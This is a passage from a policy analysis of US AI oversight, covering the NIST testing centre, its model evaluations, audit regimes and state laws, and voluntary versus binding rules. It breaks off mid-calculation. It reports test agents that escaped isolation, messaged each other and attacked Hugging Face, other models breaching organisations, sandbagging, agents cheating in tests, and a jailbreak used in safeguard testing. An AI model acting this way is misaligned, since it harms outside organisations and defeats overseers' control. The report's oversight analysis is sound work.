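Clark admitted it was "a little weird" for an AI company to make this request. Anthropic would have been one of the companies using the testbed, and voluntary testing is about the mildest oversight a developer can propose. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether regulation has to wait for good tests. The history of American car safety suggests that it doesn't. Congress ordered federal safety standards for cars in 1966, and the government began publishing crash-test comparisons only in the late 1970s. Anthropic was right that a limit on the danger itself has to wait for good tests, but other regulation does not.

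### One testing centre with three names

The Commerce Department went further than Anthropic's memo and set up a federal AI testing centre within NIST in November 2023. The centre has since changed its name twice.

| Name | From | Stated emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Safety and trust, including tests of advanced models |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Standards, innovation and national security |
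| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | Much the same, with "super intelligence" in place of AI |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first change on June 3, 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The centre had never had the power to limit anyone, since its guidance and its agreements with companies were voluntary. The Commerce Department changed the centre's name but kept it inside NIST, where it went on testing models.

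NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", examples that do not include loss of human control. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

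The centre is also meant to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. This fits poorly with its other tasks, because an examiner that also promotes the industry has a reason to go easy on it. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely because of that conflict. The testing centre has no regulatory powers, so its conflict is milder, but its findings are of little use if other governments suspect that they are part of a trade policy.

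The centre is small but has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, which Transformer linked partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

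The Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft on May 5, 2026, but the announcement disappeared from its website within a week, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). People quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said White House officials had told the centre to remove it while they finished the June executive order.

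### What the evaluations measured

The clearest public example of a pre-release test is the evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which the centre and its British counterpart published in December 2024. To measure hacking ability, the American testers gave o1 software tools and had it work by itself through 40 public exercises, each of which requires breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared its results with those of earlier models on the same exercises.

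The full version of o1 solved 18 exercises (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best earlier model. It solved every exercise that any earlier model had solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them had solved. The centre drew no conclusion about whether o1 was safe to release.

The result is of limited use to a regulator for two reasons. First, the gap of ten percentage points comes from only four exercises. If two equally good models differed on four exercises, one of them would win all four by luck one time in eight. NIST has since published guidance on the statistics of such tests, AI 800-3, which recommends that evaluators state the statistical model they use. A larger set of exercises would also help. The second problem is harder to fix, because even an exact score of 45% does not measure how dangerous a model is. The exercises had known solutions and a model could attempt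 them without consequences, whereas a real network has defenders who may notice an intruder. The result was good evidence that o1 was at least as capable as its predecessors, but it gave little indication of how many attacks o1 would make possible.

In autumn 2025 the centre compared seven models that were already public, three from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American, on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. In a test of safeguards, testers used a common trick for getting around a model's restrictions. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That difference could be very useful to a customer choosing between the models, and it is more credible from a government laboratory than from a rival company. But Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance, which shows the conflict in having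 the same body examine the industry and promote it. Tests of safeguards also have to be paired with tests of ability, because a model that agrees to help with a weapon is dangerous only if its help is any good.

Models that act as agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, even if it had made a serious mistake on the way. A tester has to read every step, and a long task can have thousands of them. Agents may also cheat, a problem the centre has discussed on its research blog.

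In July 2026, more than three years after Anthropic proposed a testbed, NIST launched something like it, a programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST keeps these test questions from developers so that nobody can train a model on the answers. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI at the purchasing stage, which gives the government some of the expertise that Microsoft's 2023 purchasing plan depended on.

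### How far $10 million goes

Press reports usually put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress appropriated "up to" that amount for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so the centre could receive less. Congress set the same limit when it first funded the centre in March 2024.

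Transformer gives a higher figure of about $15 million for 2026 and says that the British institute has almost six times as much. The two accounts differ mainly because Transformer counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years:

- $10 million × 8 = $80 million for the British institute
- $15 million × almost 6 = a little under $90 million

Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The centre's annual appropriation is an eighth of that, and all the money it has in 2026, including a loan that will run out, is a sixth. The British institute has more than three times the staff and up to twice as much money per employee, which matters because good tests require spending on computing power and laboratories as well as salaries.

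A laboratory uplift study could use up the money quickly. Suppose that, without AI, 5% of novices can complete a harmless substitute for a dangerous procedure, and the centre wants to know whether Alder's model raises this to 15%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. By a standard approximation, each group then needs 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² people, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model.

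- From 5% to 15%: 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 137 people in each group
- From 5% to 10%: 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431 people in each group

If each participant cost $10,000 in laboratory time, supervision and pay, a figure chosen only for illustration, the first study would cost about $2.7 million and the second about $8.6 million. Another department might share the cost, but the second study would take most of a year's appropriation to test one model for one danger. A smaller study could easily miss a doubling in novices' success rate, which would be a serious effect. With its present budget, the centre will have to rely mostly on cheaper tests or on studies that developers run and pay for. Clark had warned in 2023 about relying on developers' studies.

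### Changing the framework's text

The centre and its parent agency need more than money. NIST is an ordinary executive branch agency, so the White House can direct its technical work. The administration used this power in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, when it ordered NIST to cut misinformation, climate change and diversity from the framework.

Commerce officials were preparing "targeted modifications" to the framework by February 2026. The American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations then asked them to keep its core structure and functions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The associations valued its common vocabulary and flexibility, and pointed out that companies had invested heavily in using it. The letter is good evidence that businesses use the framework,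 or at least have built paperwork around it. It is less reassuring about catastrophic risk, because the flexibility the associations wanted to protect also lets Alder choose its own risk tolerance.

The revision was under way in mid-2026. On September 30 NIST still listed the framework on its main AI page, along with a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. That profile could help operators who want to install AI, but it concerns their use of AI, not the companies that train frontier models.

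The deletions themselves would probably have little effect on how a developer handles dangerous capabilities, since none of the deleted topics concerns weapons, hacking or loss of control. The 2020 Act requires the framework to include common definitions of fairness and bias, so the administration could not remove those subjects entirely without new legislation. An elected government is also entitled to set priorities for its agencies.

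The precedent is more worrying than the deletions. NIST developed its text through 18 months of workshops and comments, and the White House then chose which topics to remove without first gathering new evidence. An administration that can remove references to climate change because it dislikes the subject could also weaken the passage on stopping development when catastrophic risks are present, perhaps at the request of a company with a model to release.

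### Publishing less and reporting to the White House

In June 2026 White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the new executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried. The centre continued testing internally. Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group tasks that the centre was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role.

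The halt was not complete. In October the centre, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued voluntary guidance on handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or tests. By late November the centre's website listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, after the order to stop. If the exception covers only foreign models, the public will learn about the weaknesses of Chinese systems but very little about those of the American systems that most Americans use.

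On November 8, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was acting as its director. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, described the request to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. This is fairly weak evidence for the reporting arrangement, but the lack of a permanent director is on record, and Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

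Critics feared that the administration might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, saw a push to treat model safety as a national security matter, which requires secrecy and leaves consumer protection, privacy and civil rights in the background. Others thought that being closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

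Events earlier in 2026 give that second view some support. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outside business leaders had more influence. Distance from the White House had not made the centre powerful, which limited what it could prevent.

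Access would be worth having if the centre could still publish its findings. Suppose it concludes that Alder's model gives novices real help with a virus, and Alder's chief executive complains to the White House. If the centre has to publish, officials can overrule it only publicly and with a stated reason. If it reports only to a White House office, officials can ask for milder wording, and nobody outside will know that a stronger version existed.

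The administration has become more secretive. In November 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents about the voluntary federal testing arrangement, despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

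OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre, according to Transformer. The American testers may have found some that the government kept private, but the public had more evidence about these models from the British testers.

### Putting the centre into law

A Commerce Secretary created the centre, and a later one could close it. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the Great American AI Act, wants to establish it in law. He argued at a hearing in January 2026 that it would be unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should put the centre into law, but wanted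 it to concentrate on standards. Obernolte put more weight on model evaluations, which he expected to help sector regulators.

His AI Security and Innovation Act passed the House science committee unanimously on June 25. It would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient", but a House procedural rule had capped it at $20 million. He offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Twenty million dollars would be double the present appropriation but about a quarter of the implied British budget. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

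The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within the department. Some members have discussed the Energy, State or Defense Departments, according to Transformer. The Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding that a profitable model is dangerous. The Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers, but moving the centre there could make it harder to publish results or work with outside researchers. None of these departments is independent of the president, so a duty to publish and a fixed term for the director would probably protect the centre's findings better than moving it.

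*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill had not reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte said that day that the House might combine it with the other bills in the package and vote on them in December.

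## Checking whether developers do what the framework says

The federal testing centre examines models but does not normally check whether a developer set a risk tolerance before training, showed the safety report to an executive, or acted on its own test results. NIST doesn't check these things either, and it doesn't certify companies that follow the framework. Anyone who wanted to base duties on the framework therefore also needed a form of conformity assessment, a procedure for checking whether someone has met a standard.

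### Four levels of assurance

Self-attestation, which the government tried with its software suppliers, is the weakest level of checking. The buyer or regulator sees a signature and perhaps a short form. Alder could sign honestly, since its model is within the risk tolerance it set for itself. A false statement can lead to a lawsuit, but only after someone discovers that it is false.

A customer can ask for more before it signs a contract. A hospital group might send Alder a questionnaire, read summaries of its tests and try the model on its own cases. The group can also refuse to buy, which gives Alder a reason to answer. But the hospital will look for wrong drug doses and leaks of patient data, because those are the risks it would bear. It has little reason to test whether the model helps strangers make a pathogen, so Alder could pass many such reviews without being asked about that risk.

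An independent auditor reads the developer's internal records and interviews its staff. This can catch lapses that customers would never see, such as Alder skipping a biology test its policy promised or releasing a model before the safety report. The auditor compares what Alder did with what it said it would do, so a lenient policy is easy to satisfy. Alder also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor that wants next year's contract a reason not to be strict.

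Government testers can run the model themselves, and some may know things about weapons that private auditors aren't cleared to learn. They might find that Alder's estimate of the added risk rests on a weak test. However, they see one version of the model for a few weeks, and Alder could retrain it or loosen its safeguards afterwards. A capable model might also perform below its real ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If the government has set no limit, Alder can release the model whatever the testers find.

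Government testing is the strongest level for finding out what a model can do, but it reveals little about how Alder guards its weights or handles complaints from staff. An audit is better for those questions, so neither can replace the other.

### The Commerce Department's inquiry

On April 13, 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* describes the request, which had 34 questions, many about audits, assessments and certifications. NTIA took its definition of trustworthy AI from the list of characteristics in NIST's framework.

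NTIA received more than 1,400 comments. Anthropic's, submitted in June 2023, bears most directly on frontier models. It said that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating advanced AI systems, and it called for auditors who had technical knowledge and could protect the secrets they saw. The lack of such a process made it hard to audit a developer against the framework. Under Measure 2.6, a developer has to demonstrate that its system is safe, and an auditor can hardly confirm this if nobody agrees on how to demonstrate it.

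NTIA published Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024) on March 27. Its recommendations went well beyond having developers vouch for their own practices. According to NTIA's summary, federal agencies should require independent audits and regulatory inspections of high-risk models, and government suppliers should adopt sound assurance practices. The government could also keep registries of AI audits, harmful incidents and high-risk uses.

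NTIA (2024) also recommended that the government work with others to create guidelines for AI audits and auditors. The framework was 14 months old by then, so NTIA evidently did not think it gave auditors enough to work from.

Critics objected to the cost of audits. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that American businesses should spend their money on AI developers, not on "more auditors and lawyers", and preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. Her cost objection is reasonable for a small firm that uses AI to sort invoices, but much weaker for frontier developers. For a company with $500 million in revenue, even a $5 million audit would cost only 1% of that.

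### Five outcomes an auditor might check

An auditor checking Alder against the framework would first need to know which parts to check. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may choose which categories to apply. Alder could therefore ask for an audit of only the 20 subcategories it does best and truthfully announce that it had passed. At a minimum, an audit report should state which of the 72 subcategories the auditor examined and who chose them.

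The outcomes also differ greatly in how far an auditor can verify them from paper. Here are five.

| Subcategory | What the auditor would ask for | Do records settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6: an inventory of AI systems | The inventory, and computing bills to see whether any model is missing | Yes, mostly |
| Map 1.5: risk tolerances set and documented | A dated document and evidence of who approved it | Yes |
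| Measure 1.3: assessors who did not build the system | Names, job histories and the dates of each assessment | Yes |
| Map 5.1: the likelihood and magnitude of each impact | The estimates and the reasoning behind them | No; a biologist has to judge whether the estimate is sound |
| Measure 2.6: the system is safe and within the tolerance | The safety report, the test data and the model | No; the auditor has to judge the tests and probably rerun some |

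A competent auditor could check the top three rows in a week or two, and Alder would pass them all. Passing would show that Alder is an orderly company, but the public's safety depends on the last two rows. If the true yearly chance of a pandemic with Alder's model were 10 in 100,000 rather than 3, the tolerance, the inventory and the list of assessors would look the same.

In some engagements, accountants only report what they found, for example that 40 of 40 invoices had a signature. In others, they give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. An AI auditor could likewise report that Alder has a documented estimate without vouching for it. That would be honest, but readers would have to know the difference, and a company announcing a clean audit in a press release is unlikely to explain it.

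### What outside scoring of safety policies has found

An auditor of a frontier developer would spend much of the time on the developer's own safety policy, which describes how the company tests its most capable models and what it does about the results. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced such a policy, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Outsiders can score the published policies without a developer's permission.

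The most detailed attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI. It scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0% to 100%, and the more important ones got more weight. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). One researcher proposed the scores for each part, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

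Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an Emirati company, at 24%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any competitor had on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to a lack of known methods.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Score from copying the best provisions |
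|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The gap between the framework and what companies do is widest in governance, even though companies can borrow practices from banks and airlines. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive whose job is to manage risk. Companies also do badly at analysing risk, but that is easier to understand because nobody has a settled method for it.

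Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. NIST had asked for this in Map 1.5 almost three years earlier, and it is one of the easiest outcomes for an auditor to verify. Policies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Some companies may have a precise tolerance that they keep private, but then the public cannot hold them to it.

Stelling and colleagues found two other gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of danger not already on its list, and plans for preventing loss of human control mostly described research still to be done. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, which has the same flaw as the moving baseline that let Birch release its model once Alder had released an identical one.

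The scores have serious limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They scored policies as written, so a careless company with a good document can outscore a careful one with a thin document. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results its policy had promised. They also scored whether a policy contained a process, not how good the process was, so a company could earn points for a threshold set too high to catch anything.

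Another scorer might also have reached different numbers. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counted research and other evidence besides the policy. The SaferAI reviewers revised their scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores are consistent but don't show how often the reviewers disagreed at first. SaferAI had also helped write G42's policy, which came third. The team disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

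The low percentages are therefore good evidence that an auditor with only the published policy often could not tell whether the company had followed it, but weak evidence that companies are reckless.

### Reading one policy as an auditor would

Microsoft revised its policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in February 2026, after the SaferAI team had finished scoring. The framework covers five dangerous abilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, advanced autonomy, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation of people. Microsoft rates each model low, medium, high or critical, and a model rated high or critical needs further safeguards before release. Its policy is to release such a model only once the rating has come down to low or medium, so two executives' signatures would not be enough to release it earlier.

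An auditor could check much of this from records, because a missed step would leave a missing file or a wrong date. Microsoft promises to screen models at four points, from pre-training to just before deployment, and at least every six months afterwards. Each in-depth evaluation must come with a statement of its assumptions and weaknesses. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, must receive the ratings from before and after the safeguards, and the company must publish important changes to the policy within 30 days.

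The ratings need judgement. For biological weapons, a model is a medium risk if it gives an expert "some assistance" with a known threat, and a high risk if it gives a person with an ordinary science degree "meaningful uplift". Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility while the science is young, which is a fair reason. But if a laboratory study found that a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, two auditors could disagree about whether that uplift was meaningful, and the release depends on that judgement.

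Microsoft also compares a model with what attackers can already get elsewhere, so its baseline changes. If a competitor's release lowered a model's rating, an auditor would have no grounds to object, since the policy allows it.

Microsoft has not yet written any thresholds for loss of control and manipulation and says it is still researching them, so an auditor could confirm only that research is under way. Microsoft does promise in the policy to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot "sufficiently mitigate". This is close to the wording NIST used in the second draft of its stop clause, and again the company decides what is sufficient.

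NIST's framework plays a modest role in checking what developers do. Microsoft writes that it "leverages" the framework when it develops generative AI, but it lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards for which its products have certificates. The different wording is accurate because outside bodies can certify companies to the ISO standard, and no equivalent exists for the framework.

Even so, a policy of this kind gives an auditor more to check than the framework does. Suppose Alder adopted Microsoft's policy. A model that made a deadly pathogen easier to produce would probably rate high or critical, and Alder could not release it until safeguards had brought the rating down. If the auditor found that Alder was already selling a model its own records rated high, Alder would fail the audit, no matter how many deaths it was willing to tolerate.

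### Audit duties in state law

Illinois is the first state to require such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. Its main duties apply to the same large developers as California's and New York's laws. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

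According to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assess its internal controls, identify any material failures and recommend improvements where appropriate. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the text that the Senate sent to the House, shows how legislators tried to keep the auditor independent and informed:

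- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.
- The auditor must have people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.
- The developer may make the auditor work on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
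- The lead auditor signs the report, which names everyone who took part and any conflicts of interest.

These rules work well against crude ways of buying a good result, but they leave Alder free to choose its auditor and to replace a strict one the following year. Financial audits had the same weakness, and after Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. In 2025, California's Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a much smaller step, a public register of AI auditors with a way to report misconduct. Such a register would not require frontier developers to hire an auditor listed on it, and California's frontier law, SB 53, does not require audits.

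Accounts conflict on whether New York's law requires an independent audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that it requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. The law firms Cooley and Latham & Watkins found no such requirement. They are more likely to be right because they compared the statutes provision by provision.

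TechNet, an industry group, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reported. The complaint is partly justified. Cooley also thinks these audits differ from familiar ones because they involve complex judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. But many of the Illinois auditor's decisions are more mundane, such as whether the developer published its safety plan, reviewed its assessments before a release and sent the state its summaries on time.

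A larger problem is that developers still choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, as they do in California. Alder could choose thresholds that its model will never reach and receive a clean report every year. Journalists and legislators could at least see from the published summary that the thresholds were high.

Cooley warns clients that an audit report can become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit. For the public, that is one of the law's main benefits, though it may also tempt companies to keep fewer records that could be used against them. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. The engrossed bill also lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law or guidance document instead, if it requires independent audits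 at least as strict. NIST's framework doesn't require audits, so it would not qualify.

### The test agents that got out

No state audit requirement was in force in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test reached systems outside the tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, with the earliest breach in April.

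These incidents are a useful check on the framework because NIST wrote it long before anyone had to run tests like these. Several of the framework's outcomes apply here.

| Outcome in the framework | What happened at OpenAI | Would an audit of records have shown the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 4.3: practices that enable testing and the identification of incidents | The victim announced the incident before OpenAI had traced it | Perhaps, if the auditor asked who watched the tests |
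| Measure 2.7: security and resilience evaluated and documented | The isolation between agents failed | Probably not; a document describing the isolation would have passed |
| Manage 2.4: a way to switch off systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use | Nobody stopped the agents in time | Probably not; a written procedure would have passed |
| Measure 2.4: monitoring of the system "when in production" | The agents were in a test, not in production | No; the outcome did not apply |

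The last row shows a gap in the framework. Under Manage 4.1, NIST likewise asks for post-deployment monitoring plans, so a developer could meet both outcomes without monitoring its test environment. The framework has this gap because in January 2023 an unreleased model seemed unlikely to hurt outsiders.

An auditor with technical skill could have done better by trying to get out of the test environment, as security firms do when a bank hires them to attack its network. This would have had the best chance with Anthropic's incidents, since a wrong setting is the sort of fault inspections find. But settings can change from one test to the next. If a developer ran 500 tests with agents in a year and five had faulty isolation, an auditor who inspected 25 at random would have about a 23% chance of picking at least one of the five. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have to inspect 184. Automatic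 checks before every test would work better than an annual visit, and the auditor could then verify that the checks ran.

Hundreds of agents acting together against another company would have been harder to foresee. An auditor tests for the dangers on the list, and Stelling and colleagues had found that companies had almost no process for adding new ones.

The Illinois law would help somewhat if the same thing happened in 2028. Developers will have to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the auditor will be able to ask for that assessment. Their duty to report incidents is narrower, because the engrossed bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count only if the agents had deceived their own developer to escape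 its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

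## Weighing voluntary standards against binding rules for catastrophic risk

An audit compares what Alder did with what Alder promised, so its value depends on how demanding the promise was. In 2023 people disagreed about how to make such promises demanding. Supporters of a standards-led approach wanted published technical guidance that companies would adopt by choice, or because a buyer, court or insurer expected it. Supporters of binding rules wanted legal duties, with penalties, for every developer. Some wanted both, including Microsoft, whose plan proposed NIST's framework for government purchasing and licences for the most capable models.

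### The case for standards

Most of the people who have trained a frontier model work for a handful of companies, and much of the knowledge about how these models fail is in those companies' internal records. Legislators who write detailed requirements without that knowledge will probably get some of them wrong. Companies may also speak more freely to an agency that cannot fine them. These are good reasons to let engineers help draft the standards, but weaker reasons to make the standards voluntary, because regulators also take comments from industry before they issue a rule.

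Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. NIST can change a document without a vote in Congress, but it has not always been quick. It published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 and revised it twice in the next ten years, in April 2018 and February 2024. Colorado, by contrast, passed an AI law and replaced it within two years.

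In February 2026, the American Bankers Association and other trade groups told the Commerce Department that the AI framework gives everyone a "common language" and that its voluntary approach lets it work across jurisdictions in the United States and abroad, according to ABA Banking Journal. A developer that sells in Texas, Britain and Japan faces three sets of laws but can describe its testing in the same terms in each. A shared vocabulary also helps with catastrophic risk, because people around the world can often use a model soon after its release, and governments will find it easier to warn each other if they mean the same thing by "loss of control".

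Early rules can also make a bad test permanent, as Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 even though they favoured regulation. A recent example is pipeline security, where the federal government gave operators only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines until 2021. On May 7, 2021, a ransomware attack stopped the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The Transportation Security Administration issued its first binding directive about three weeks later and added detailed technical requirements in July. Operators complained that some of these did not suit the equipment that runs pipelines, and a year later the agency rewrote the directive to focus on outcomes. Alder's biology tests are much less settled than network security was in 2021, so a rushed rule about them could be worse.

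A voluntary standard can also gain legal weight without a statute. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard helps show what that involves. If Alder skipped a test that NIST recommends and someone died as a result, the victim's lawyer would show the jury the recommendation. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug operators supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

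Insurers could add pressure by charging less to developers that follow a standard, which works well for losses that insurers can pay. American law requires nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide roughly $16 billion for an accident. That is less than 0.2% of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster. An insurer whose cover for Alder was limited to a few billion dollars would have little reason to care whether the damage was $20 billion or $10 trillion.

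### The case for binding rules

The best-known civil-society criticism of the voluntary approach in 2023 was Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), written with the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The three groups published it on August 10, less than three weeks after the White House pledges. CyberScoop described it as a response to the frameworks companies were proposing and to the voluntary approach gaining ground in Washington.

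The three groups thought that any system would fail if it relied on voluntary compliance or handed important parts of the process to industry. They were also sceptical of complex schemes based mainly on audits, especially by a company's own staff or paid contractors. They argued that such schemes strengthen the largest companies, burden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They wanted regulators to start by enforcing existing law on discrimination, consumer protection and competition. In their view, new law should consist of "bright-line rules", which leave little room for argument about whether someone has broken them, and companies should have to prove at each stage that their systems are not harmful.

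Their bright-line rules included bans on social scoring, predictive policing and fully automated hiring and firing. They also wanted to bar the dominant cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from owning large commercial AI models, because they thought combining the two businesses was driving a race to release unsafe products.

Most of this concerned everyday harms, and the groups suspected that industry leaders talked about extinction partly to delay accountability. Their preference for bright lines is harder to apply to pandemic risk. An inspector can tell whether a city uses social scoring, but nobody has drawn a comparable line for how much biological knowledge is too much in a model. A clear rule is possible for some related conduct, such as releasing a model without any outside test of its biological knowledge.

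Their point about the burden of proof applies much better. They compared AI with medicines, where about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market, but said they were not necessarily calling for an equivalent of the FDA. If companies had to prove safety, uncertainty about Alder's model would count against release, as it would under a licence. Under a voluntary standard, Alder can choose the estimate that suits it best.

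Three years later, Representative Josh Gottheimer made the same case on national security grounds. According to MeriTalk, he argued on November 17, 2026, that voluntary testing could not replace government reviews of powerful models before release. He said outside testing organisations could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to take over the government's role.

Critics of the standards-led approach also point out that companies help write the standards that apply to them, as Microsoft did with the AI framework. Manufacturers help write aviation standards too, but a regulator decides whether a standard is good enough to use in certifying aircraft. NIST has no such role for AI models.

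A developer that ignores a voluntary standard matters most when the danger is misuse. Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of accidentally causing a disaster, and four of them adopt a standard that cuts their risk by 90%.

- before: 5 × 1 in 10,000 = 5 in 10,000
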